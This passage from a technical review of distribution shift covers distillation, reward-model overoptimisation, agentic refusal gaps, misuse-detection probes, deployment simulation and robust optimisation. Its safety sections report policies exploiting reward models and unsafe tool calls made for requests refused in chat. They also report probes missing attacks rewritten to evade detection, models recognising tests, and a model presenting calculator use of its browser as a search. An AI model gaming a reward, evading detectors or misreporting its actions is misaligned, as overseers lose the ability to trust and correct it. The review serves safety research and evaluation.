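and otherwise trains the student to imitate the teacher's most likely tokens at that prefix. For the equals sign in the example, the probability is 0.02/0.50, or 4%. The other 96% of the time, the student gets direct training towards "×". The method also starts some answers with text by the teacher. With a student of 1.5 billion parameters and a teacher of 7 billion, the average score on three mathematics tests rose from 41.3 to 46.8 with ordinary on-policy distillation and to 49.9 with the new method.

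A stronger teacher model doesn't always produce a better student model. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the two models need compatible ways of reasoning, and the teacher must have abilities that the student's earlier training didn't cover.

### Can fixed text work as well?

Developers often train several specialist models from the same starting point, for example one for mathematics and another for using software tools, and then combine their skills in a single student. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 use on-policy distillation for this, while MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash use SFT on text by the specialists. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, compared the two approaches on four models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, tuning each method separately. For the largest model,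 they found:

| Skills to combine | Training text | Share of specialists' gains recovered | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, instructions, databases | Teachers' answers | 98.2% | 26 |
| Mathematics, instructions, databases | Student's answers | 97.9% | 383 |
| Three tasks with many steps | Teachers' answers | 99.0% | 18 |
| Three tasks with many steps | Student's answers | 99.3% | 416 |

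The differences in recovery are no larger than the variation between runs, but on-policy training took 15 to 23 times as much processor time. These times exclude writing the teachers' answers, which a developer does once and can reuse across many training runs.

Xie and colleagues attribute much of the reported advantage of on-policy distillation to weak SFT baselines, for two reasons. The first is the learning rate, which alone changed SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 percentage points. In their tests, the best rates for methods using fixed text were about five times higher than for on-policy methods, so a shared rate puts one side at a disadvantage. The second is the quality of the teachers' answers. Keeping only the correct or successful ones raised SFT's recovery by 6.5 to 7 points, but raised that of the on-policy methods by at most 1.6. This makes sense because SFT copies every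 token of a failed answer, whereas on-policy distillation uses only the prompts from the teachers' data.

They then repeated four published comparisons, tuned both methods, and gave SFT only successful answers. The table shows the on-policy advantage in percentage points.

| Comparison | As published | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | 34.3 | 2.8 |
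| ReOPD | 6.0 | 0.1 |

Most of the advantage disappears, although on-policy distillation still scores higher in all four cases. For TCOD, much of the difference vanished before any tuning, because Xie and colleagues' first attempt at SFT scored 65.7 instead of the published 28.8. They tuned three of the four comparisons on the same benchmarks they reported results on, so those scores may be slightly too high.

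These results are compatible with the large gains for compressed models. In the main experiments, the student has the same architecture and starting parameters as its teachers, so it could represent any one of them exactly. Foster and colleagues' theory predicts that when the model family contains the expert, imitation with the log loss needn't get worse as answers get longer. A model with two or three bits per parameter can't reproduce its full-precision teacher, so some error remains, and the choice of training prefixes matters more.

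Model capacity is only part of the explanation, however. Xie and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 8-billion-parameter teachers, where we might expect on-policy distillation to do better. On the three tasks with many steps, SFT recovered 99.3% of the teachers' gains, while on-policy distillation recovered 73.3%. But SFT also lowered the student's scores on other tasks by an average of 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for on-policy distillation. In this case, a developer who needs only the new skills would therefore prefer SFT, while one who wants to preserve the student's other abilities has a reason to pay for on-policy training.

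Changing the labels can also reduce exposure bias without any text from the student. A *hard label* is the single token the teacher generated, and a *soft label* is the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues found that students trained on a mixture of the two matched the teacher less closely on the teacher's text than students trained on soft labels alone. The students trained on the mixture still did better on benchmarks, because their exposure bias fell by more than their training error rose.

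The proposed explanation is that some tokens matter much more than others. A wrong sign can ruin a calculation, while "great" in place of "excellent" does no harm. Hard labels concentrate the student's probability on one token, which helps where the choice must be exact, and soft labels preserve variety elsewhere. With unlimited data and the usual divergence, both have the same optimum, so the benefit of mixing them must come from limited data, limited capacity or the course of training. Across seven teacher-student pairs, methods that adjust the mix of hard and soft labels to the prefix beat on-policy baselines with about a tenth of the training compute.

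## What does the mismatch do to reward models, safety training and misuse detectors?

Three learned components help keep language models useful and safe, and each of them often receives inputs unlike its training data:

| Component | Sampling measure | Task distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, which scores answers | Answers by the model before reinforcement learning | Answers by the model as reinforcement learning changes it |
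| Safety training, which teaches refusals | Harmful requests in a chat | Harmful requests to an agent with tools |
| Misuse detector, which flags harmful requests | Mostly short, labelled prompts | Everything users send, including very long inputs |

### Reward models and the policies trained against them

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a developer samples pairs of answers from a language model, and people choose the better answer in each. A *reward model* learns a score $R$ such that the probability that people prefer answer $a_1$ to $a_0$ is $\sigma(R(a_1)-R(a_0))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers get higher scores.

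The last step changes the reward model's inputs systematically, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they are good or the reward model merely overrates them. In the simplest case, *best-of-n sampling*, a program draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With $n=1{,}000$, the kept answer is almost always among the 1% that the reward model ranks highest. The reward model's accuracy on the other 99% then hardly matters, although those answers made up nearly all of its training data.

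Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what this does to the quality of the answers. Human labels are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of them. As optimisation against a small model continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, these formulas fit the gold score well:

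$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

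Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers leaving the training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to prefer length, and the policy may then write answers that are far too long. Random errors in the scores can't easily explain the fall. If the small model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both Gaussian, selecting for a high score partly selects for high noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than expected but never falls. Noise with another distribution could make it fall, so the first explanation is an interpretation of the curves. It fits the finding that $\beta$ was smaller for larger reward models, which can represent the gold model more accurately.

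The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original policy. In these experiments, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later work found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

### Reweighting old comparisons or collecting new ones

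Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the problem as covariate shift with a misspecified model, since a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with importance weights. Unusually, they know the density ratio exactly, because both policies give a probability for any answer. For a prompt $s$ with answers $a_0$ and $a_1$, the weight is

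$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_0\mid s)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(a_1\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_0\mid s)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_1\mid s)}$$

Even with exact weights, the effective sample size is too small. For best-of-1,000 sampling, the expected square of the weight is about 500 for one answer and 250,000 for a pair, so even 90,000 comparisons would have an effective sample size below one. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments, which turns a density ratio of a million into a weight of 1.014.

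It would be surprising if such flat weights changed the reward model much, yet the full method did well. With a policy of 1 billion parameters that summarised forum posts, the share of summaries that a gold model preferred to the reference rose from 62.9% with ordinary RLHF to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. But the method also changes the penalty, which now keeps the policy near its most recent version instead of the original one. A separate test, with one run per version, shows how much this matters:

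| Version | Preferred to the reference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 59.6% |
| New penalty only | 67.5% |
| New penalty and retrained reward model, two stages | 68.6% |
| New penalty and retrained reward model, three stages | 71.7% |

The new penalty alone accounts for about two thirds of the gain. None of these versions retrains the reward model with equal weights, so the table doesn't show whether the weights contribute to the rest of the gain. The better evidence for weighting comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units. With full weights, the policy got close to the best possible reward in three stages, while ordinary training stalled.

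The alternative is to collect new labels on the current policy's answers, much as DAgger does for imitation learning. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, again with a gold model in place of people. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model chose between the answers, and they trained a new reward model on the choices. Strong optimisation pushed the gold score below its starting value after one round, but after four rounds the score stayed positive at the same distance from the original policy, however they combined the data from different rounds.

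The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, but by the last round it also had four times as much data. The version trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons is a fairer test of fresh data. It also did much better than the first round, so the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number.

Most of the benefit came within three rounds. Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns. Under their formula, dividing the distance $d$ equally among $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score, so the second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$ but the fourth only $0.29\,\beta d$. The comparison is loose, because the formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting from the original policy every time. Continuing from a policy that had already exploited the reward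 model often failed, even with a better reward model. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every version. The models were small (410 million parameters in the policy and at most 160 million in the reward model), so the number of useful rounds could differ for large ones.

### Refusing in a chat and refusing as an agent

Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, often with examples in which a user asks a question and the model answers in text. An *agent* is a model that can also act, by writing *tool calls* that make a program search a database, send an email or run code. According to *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), a chat input contains a general system prompt and the user's request, while an agent's input also has a description of its role, instructions for using tools and a specification of each tool. The model should still refuse harmful requests,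 so this is a covariate shift. If the safety training contains no tool calls, the developer can't correct the mismatch by reweighting the training examples.

Several recent tests found that models refuse less reliably as agents. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that accept images and text on the same harmful requests with and without tools. With tools, the share of requests they failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points on average, from 40.7% to 47.7% for open-weight models and from 22.1% to 26.3% for proprietary ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate without tools, but its rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1% with them.

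The gap can be much larger when the harm lies in the tool call itself. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what models wrote in a chat with the actions they selected. Refusal rates in chat poorly predicted the safety of tool calls. In some cases, a model made unsafe calls for as many as 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal that accompanies refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Artificially restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five, so the weaker signal is at most part of the explanation.

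These tests compare two settings and leave the training unchanged, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from a lack of agentic examples. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained three open-weight models to refuse in plain text, with no tool calls in the training data, and then tested them on 296 harmful behaviours that the training had not included. The share of harmful requests that reached a tool fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. Refusals learned in text can therefore carry over to tool calls, but the size of the effect varied threefold between models, and the paper concludes that text training isn't a reliable way to control tool use. Each result comes from a single run with one training recipe.

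A developer can also bring the training distribution closer to the task by training on agentic examples. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) does this with about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. Some tasks are harmful, some are harmless, and others can be done either safely or unsafely, so the model can't simply learn to refuse whenever it has tools. A language model compares pairs of attempts, and its judgments supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The evidence that the gap exists is currently stronger than the evidence about how best to close it. We still need a direct comparison of training on text refusals, tool decisions and a mixture of the two with the same training budget, which *Before Retrieval Begins* recommends as future work.

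### Misuse detectors and long inputs

Some developers also run a separate detector on users' requests. Reading every request with a second language model takes a lot of computation. An *activation probe* takes less because it is a small classifier that uses the numbers the main model has already computed while reading the input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) developed probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of these probes on prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens, but Gemini accepts up to about a million.

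The standard *attention probe* scores each token and takes an average of the scores using learned weights. This average depends on the length of the input, so a probe that works on short inputs may not work on long ones. Kramár and colleagues tried adding long inputs to the training data. They also tried a probe that averages only within windows of ten tokens and reports the highest window score.

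| Probe | Harmful long inputs missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmful short inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, short training inputs | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Attention, long training inputs added | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| Windows, short training inputs | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention, scored by its highest tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% | 8.4% |

All four probes perform about equally well in the last column, so a developer who tested only on short attacks would not have seen the difference.

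Adding long inputs to the training data worked slightly better than using windows, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the model's activations on these inputs don't fit in the processors' memory. The window design needs no long training data, but it relies on the assumption that the probe receives much the same input from ten neighbouring tokens whether the full text is long or short.

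Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer inputs, as the last row shows. Suppose a harmless window has a one in a million chance of scoring above the threshold. If windows were independent, an input with 1,000 of them would set off a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one with a million would do so 63% of the time. Averaging within windows before taking the maximum reduces stray high scores.

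The 3.0% may be slightly optimistic, because Kramár and colleagues picked the window probe after comparing many designs on the same test data, and the long inputs were synthetic. The design didn't solve other shifts. The probe missed 26% of attacks in multi-turn conversations, even though the training data included such conversations, and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. People who want to misuse a model react to its detector, so here too the task distribution depends on the detector itself. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a better design and more varied training data.

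False alarms matter a great deal because attacks are rare. The window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the probe would raise about 7,000 false alarms and catch 91 attacks in a million prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when choosing each probe's threshold. They also tried a *cascade*, in which the probe decides the clear cases and a language model checks the rest. Passing 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty was large.

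### Testing on real conversations

Safety tests also draw their prompts from a distribution, and developers often choose a difficult one. In the system card for GPT-5.4, for example, OpenAI explains that it built one set of test prompts around cases that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Such a test is useful for finding weaknesses, but not for estimating how often a model will misbehave in use.

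Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, draw the test inputs from real usage instead. They:

1. take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, from users who allow this use, and remove identifying information;
2. cut each conversation after one of the user's messages;
3. let the new model write the next answer;
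4. have another model check each answer for known kinds of misbehaviour.

The share of bad answers estimates the rate after release:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(h_i,y_i),\qquad h_i\sim\nu_{\text{old}},\quad y_i\sim\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid h_i)$$

where $h_i$ is the conversation so far, $y_i$ is the new answer, and $g$ is 1 if the checker finds misbehaviour and 0 otherwise. No density ratio is needed if conversations with the new model will resemble those with the old one. The answers themselves come from the new model, so that part of the distribution is already right.

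OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts for several GPT-5 models were typically off by a factor of 1.5. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least that factor between models, the forecasts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. A stronger baseline was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The simulation didn't beat this baseline over all 20 behaviours on the measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance, though it was usually closer for the behaviours that changed most.

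The worst forecast was of how often a model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, they ran GPT-5.4 on its own later conversations, which removes the difference in inputs. Most of the large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This result is encouraging about the shift in inputs, but it covers only successive versions of one chat product. A new tool or a different group of users could change the inputs much more.

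A less representative sample gave worse forecasts. The average error factor was 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and 1.75 with recent private data. Using real conversations also reduces the mismatch that can arise when a model recognises a test and behaves differently. When asked whether a conversation was a test, GPT-5.2 answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

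Random samples are much less useful for rare harms. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 90% chance of containing no examples. Finding none in a million conversations shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3 per million, which would still allow 3,000 failures in a billion. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. The checker's mistakes also matter more for rare behaviours. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, a behaviour with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 will appear about 11 times as common as it is.

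Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and using weights to correct for the oversampling. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a failure, and 90% of failures occur in an identifiable 1% of conversations. A uniform sample of a million conversations would contain one failure on average. If half the sample came from the risky group, it would contain about 45, each with a weight of 0.02. This makes the estimate far more precise for the risky group, but the sample would probably contain no failures from outside it, so the developer has to know in advance which conversations are risky. If a new ability leads to failures in conversations that users have never had before, old conversations contain no examples to weight, and developers need tests designed for that ability.

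## When is reweighting the wrong remedy?

A model can do badly on its task for several reasons, and reweighting corrects only one of them. A developer who has some labelled task inputs can look for the cause by changing the training:

1. Train on a quarter, a half and all of the training data, and measure the error on the task each time. If the error is still falling, more data will help. If it has levelled off, more data from the same source won't.
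2. Train a larger model on the same data. If the task error falls sharply, the original model lacked capacity.
3. Train a model of the original size on labelled task inputs. If the error disappears, the model was able to do the task, and the fault lies in the training data.

If none of these changes helps, the recorded inputs may not contain enough information to predict the output.

In the bent-line problem, the developer can remove the error either by using a larger, more flexible model or by reweighting the data so that the model trains only on the task's inputs. Reweighting makes more sense if the model has to stay small, as a surrogate may when a simulator calls it millions of times.

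These tests need enough labels to detect a difference. If a classifier is right on 70% of the task's inputs, its measured accuracy on 250 of them has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so an apparent gain of 2 points could easily be chance.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, express the third test as a number, the *relative regret*:

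$$\frac{R_\nu(\theta_\rho)}{R_\nu(\theta_\nu)}-1$$

Relative regret is the percentage by which the task risk of the model that is best for the training data exceeds that of the model that is best for the task. In the earlier two-region example, these risks are 41 and 25, so the relative regret is 64%. Liu and colleagues computed it for five data sets that researchers often use to test models across demographic groups. They trained on the largest group and tested on the smallest, and the regret was small, so no correction could have gained much.

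A large regret doesn't yet justify reweighting, because it also arises when the correct outputs have changed.

### Changed inputs or changed answers

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop in performance between these two causes. We can compare the answers of two populations only at inputs that occur in both, so they define a *shared distribution* that is high where both densities are high:

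$$s(x)\;\propto\;\frac{\rho(x)\,\nu(x)}{\rho(x)+\nu(x)}$$

Let $r_\rho(x)$ be the model's average loss at input $x$ when the correct answers come from the training population, and $r_\nu(x)$ its average loss when they come from the task. The rise in loss from training to task is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[r_\rho]-\mathbb{E}_\rho[r_\rho]}_{\text{more of the hard inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[r_\nu-r_\rho]}_{\text{changed answers}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\nu[r_\nu]-\mathbb{E}_s[r_\nu]}_{\text{rare or new inputs}}$$

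For example, suppose a model predicts whether people have a job:

| | Young people | Older people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training inputs | 80% | 20% |
| Share of task inputs | 20% | 80% |
| Error rate with the training population's answers | 10% | 30% |
| Error rate with the task population's answers | 10% | 40% |

The shared distribution has equal numbers of young and older people. The error rate is 14% on the training population. On the shared distribution, it is 20% with the old answers and 25% with the new ones. On the task, it is 34%. Changed answers therefore account for 5 points of the 20-point rise, and changed inputs account for the other 15.

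Cai and colleagues estimate the terms by training a classifier to distinguish training inputs from task inputs. They weight each training example by $\nu/(\rho+\nu)$, the probability that its input came from the task. Unlike the density ratio, this weight can't exceed 1. An input with a density ratio of 999 gets only about twice the weight of one with a ratio of 1, so the estimate is fairly stable. The method still needs labelled task inputs, but only enough to evaluate a model.

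Cai and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts employment from US census data. They created each shift themselves, so they knew its cause. The table gives the contributions in percentage points.

| Training data and task | More hard inputs | Changed answers | Rare or new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, then Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| People up to 25 only, then all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
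| Too many people up to 25, then all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

The West Virginia training data did not include education. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job in the two states. The model's accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. Adding education to the West Virginia data and retraining raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training examples from Maryland.

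When the training data contained nobody over 25, collecting examples from all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When older people were only under-represented, reweighting the existing examples raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The two gains come from separate experiments, so they don't show that reweighting is better than new data.

The decomposition is better at separating changed inputs from changed answers than at choosing between reweighting and new data. In the last row of the table, most of the drop falls under rare or new inputs, which would normally suggest collecting data, yet reweighting worked well. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary. The decomposition also requires some overlap between the two sets of inputs.

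Correcting for a shift in the inputs can change how a network's features relate to the correct answers. Cai and colleagues tested DANN, a method that trains a network to compute features whose distributions in the training and task data are hard to tell apart. They trained on satellite images taken before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. An ordinary network's performance dropped by 7.4 points on the newer images, and changes in the distribution of its features accounted for nearly all of the drop. DANN reduced that part to 1.7 points, but a change in the relation between its features and the correct answers accounted for another 5.3. Its total drop was 7.0 points, and it did no better on the newer images than the ordinary network.

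### How common are changed answers?

Liu and colleagues applied the same decomposition to tables of census and traffic records. They compared 22 training methods, trying 200 settings of each for every pair of populations. The table shows how much accuracy a well-tuned ensemble of decision trees lost, and how much of that loss came from changed answers.

| Prediction | Training data and task | Drop in points | Share from changed answers |
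|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California, then Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi, then Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York, then Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, then Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California, then Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York in 2010, then 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
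| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger people, then mostly older | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift artificially because they found so few natural cases in which changed inputs were the main cause.

Changed answers accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of 169 pairs of populations, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%. The paper also describes the 169 both as the pairs with drops above 8 points and as all possible pairs in the main settings. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but changed answers were clearly the more common cause in these data.

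Liu and colleagues suspect that missing information is the main reason. A census table has only a few columns about each person, while a photograph usually contains everything needed to recognise what it shows, so changed answers should be less common in images and text. The study doesn't cover medical records, but *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, another collection of tests, includes healthcare among its 15 prediction tasks.

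Choosing a model is also harder when the same inputs have different answers in the task than in training. With the artificial age shift, accuracy on held-out training data accounted for 84% of the variation in task accuracy between models. It accounted for only 19% when the task was predicting income in Puerto Rico, and 4% when it was predicting accidents in Oregon.

Adding information about the task helped more than changing the training method. Liu and colleagues found that the income model did worst in Puerto Rico on college-educated people in fields such as business, law and education. Jobs in these fields depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the researchers added a column for English proficiency. This cut the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. The column made no significant difference when the task was South Dakota, so the right information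 to add depends on the task.

Adding 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to the 20,000 from California improved accuracy more when the 250 came from the group where the answers had changed most than when they were chosen at random. By contrast, methods that reweight or resample groups did not clearly improve on the ordinary tree ensemble.

### When the task is unknown or keeps moving

Even when the correct answers stay the same, the developer may not know which inputs the task will bring. If the inputs change slowly, regularly re-estimating the weights may be enough. In the two-region example, where the correct output is 0 in A and 10 in B, the best constant is ten times B's share of the task. If B's share has moved 10 percentage points since the last update, the out-of-date constant adds 1 to the squared error, and if it has moved 50 points, it adds 25. The added error grows with the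 square of the change, so small delays add little error.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) avoids guessing a single task distribution by minimising the worst average loss over a whole set of them. In the form that Zhai and colleagues give, the set contains every distribution $Q$ within a distance $r$ of the training distribution:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q:\;D(Q\,\|\,\rho)\le r}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,[\ell_\theta(x)]$$

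The symbol $\sup$ means the largest value over the set, and $D$ measures how different two distributions are. A common choice is the chi-squared divergence, which equals the expected square of the density ratio, minus 1. A radius of 1 then allows any weights that keep the effective sample size to at least half the actual sample size.

In the two-region example, 10% of the training inputs come from B. At a radius of 0.44, B's share can rise to 30%, and the robust model predicts 3. At a radius of 1.78 or more, the set includes an even split, and the model predicts 5. The table gives the squared error for several tasks.

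| B's share of the task | Ordinary training | Radius 0.44 | Radius 1.78 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 13 | 25 |
| 50% | 41 | 29 | 25 |
| 90% | 73 | 45 | 25 |

The most robust model has the same error whatever the task, but if the task matches the training data, this error is almost three times that of ordinary training. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes the same difficulty in choosing the radius, since a small one may exclude the real task and a large one makes the model too cautious. It also analyses *robust satisficing*, in which the developer sets an acceptable level of expected loss instead of a radius. In its theory, both methods have better guarantees under a shift than ordinary training.

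With the chi-squared divergence, $Q$ can only reweight inputs that the training distribution already produces, so DRO gives no protection against new ones. An uncertainty set based on the Wasserstein distance can include new inputs. Chi-squared DRO also concentrates on examples with a high loss, some of which may be mislabeled.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) works well in simulations where the set of distributions it guards against is right. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses DRO to choose sites for an experiment whose results will guide decisions elsewhere. The table compares the average bias of this method, in test-score points, with that of an earlier method by Olea and colleagues.

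| Size of the shift | Robust method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 2.21 | 6.95 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 8.97 |

The robust method loses very little here when there is no shift and more than halves the bias under every shift. But the simulation gave it an advantage by supplying the true value of the parameter that describes the shift.

DRO methods have done less well on real shifts. In tests by Liu and colleagues, they were competitive in three of the seven settings in the earlier table and did worse in the others. Their accuracy also varied greatly with how they were configured. It improved notably when Liu and colleagues chose the configuration using labelled data from the task, but a developer who has such data no longer faces an unknown task. In over-parameterised networks, long training can also cancel the effect of the weights.

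Tuning can fail even in small problems. *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) studies how much stock a shop should order before it knows the demand, with only 15 past observations. Two simple regularised methods did worse than plain averaging, although plain averaging was one of their possible settings. The paper attributes this to cross-validation picking the wrong setting from so few observations. DRO can also be slow. In the same tests, some of the robust optimisations didn't finish within 72 hours, and a simpler heuristic with similar results ran about a thousand times faster.

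Ordinary training may also be robust enough if the model has few options. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) proves a guarantee for ordinary training under moderate shifts when the set of possible decisions is finite. For example, if a firm is choosing among three towns for a warehouse, a small change in demand will rarely change which town is best.

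### Training after the input arrives

Another way to deal with an unknown task is to wait for each input and train for it alone. This is called *test-time training*. In the version for language models that uses nearest neighbours, a program:

1. searches the training data for the examples most similar to the new input;
2. trains a copy of the model briefly on those examples;
3. uses the copy to answer, and then discards it.

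This is an extreme form of weighting that gives a few examples positive weight and the rest zero. It doesn't need an estimate of the task distribution, so it doesn't matter whether that distribution is changing.

The bent-line problem shows why fitting a separate model near each input can work. Suppose the program fits a new line for each input $x$, using only training inputs within 0.2 of it. If $x$ is at least 0.2 from the corner, all these examples lie on one straight piece, and the prediction is exact. The largest error is 0.1, at the corner. The model family is still straight lines, but each line has to fit only a small part of the function.

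Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) offer the same explanation for large models in *Specialization after Generalization*. They propose that even these models lack the capacity to represent all their training data accurately, and that test-time training concentrates capacity on the concepts relevant to one input. If so, test-time training should help even when the task and training distributions match, and in their theoretical model it helps by a large margin. To support one of the model's assumptions, they report that a few shared concepts can explain groups of related photographs in ImageNet. They also compared models of different sizes on image and language tasks to find where specialisation helps most.

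If the 20 documents most similar to the input are copies of the same article, training on the last 19 adds almost nothing. According to *Efficient Test-Time Finetuning of LLMs via Convex Reconstruction and Gradient Caching* (2026), a method called SIFT accounts for this redundancy. The paper's own method chooses examples that are both relevant to the input and different from each other. A developer can instead put the retrieved text in the model's prompt and skip the training, but long prompts require more computation, which limits how much text can be included.

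The main drawback is time. A *Reproducibility Report* (2025) on the nearest-neighbour method found that, on modest hardware, larger models took about 100 seconds per test input on a set of mathematics problems. At that speed, 1,000 questions would take about 28 hours. Several machines could divide up the questions, but the steps of a simulation must run in order because each input depends on the previous output.

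Test-time training also relies on the old data. It can't help with an input that has no close neighbours in that data, and if the correct answers have changed, the neighbours' labels are wrong.

### Less accuracy elsewhere

When a model has limited capacity, weighting it towards one task makes it less accurate on other inputs. Yin and Li accept this for a model with a single purpose, writing that errors far from the task's inputs can be "ignored and sacrificed", but those errors matter if the purpose changes.

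In the bent-line problem with $a=1$, the line $-x$ follows the trajectory from $x=1$ exactly. If the user instead wants the trajectory from $x=-0.3$, the line is much worse than the constant from unweighted training. After ten steps of length 0.1, the true position is −0.78. The constant gives −0.80, while the line gives −0.10 because it moves the point towards zero instead of away from it.

Training a model toward one task can make it worse at others. Schreiner and colleagues' reaction-path network was much less accurate than the ANI1x network on the ANI1x test set, and the small language model that Xie, Friedman and colleagues fine-tuned on specialists' answers got worse at other tasks. Both groups changed the training data rather than the weighting of examples, but reweighting should have a similar effect on a model of limited capacity.

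The usual safeguard is to mix the weighted loss with the unweighted one:

$$(1-\beta)\,R_\rho(\theta)+\beta\,R_\nu(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\,(1-\beta+\beta\,w(x))\,\ell_\theta(x)\,\big]$$

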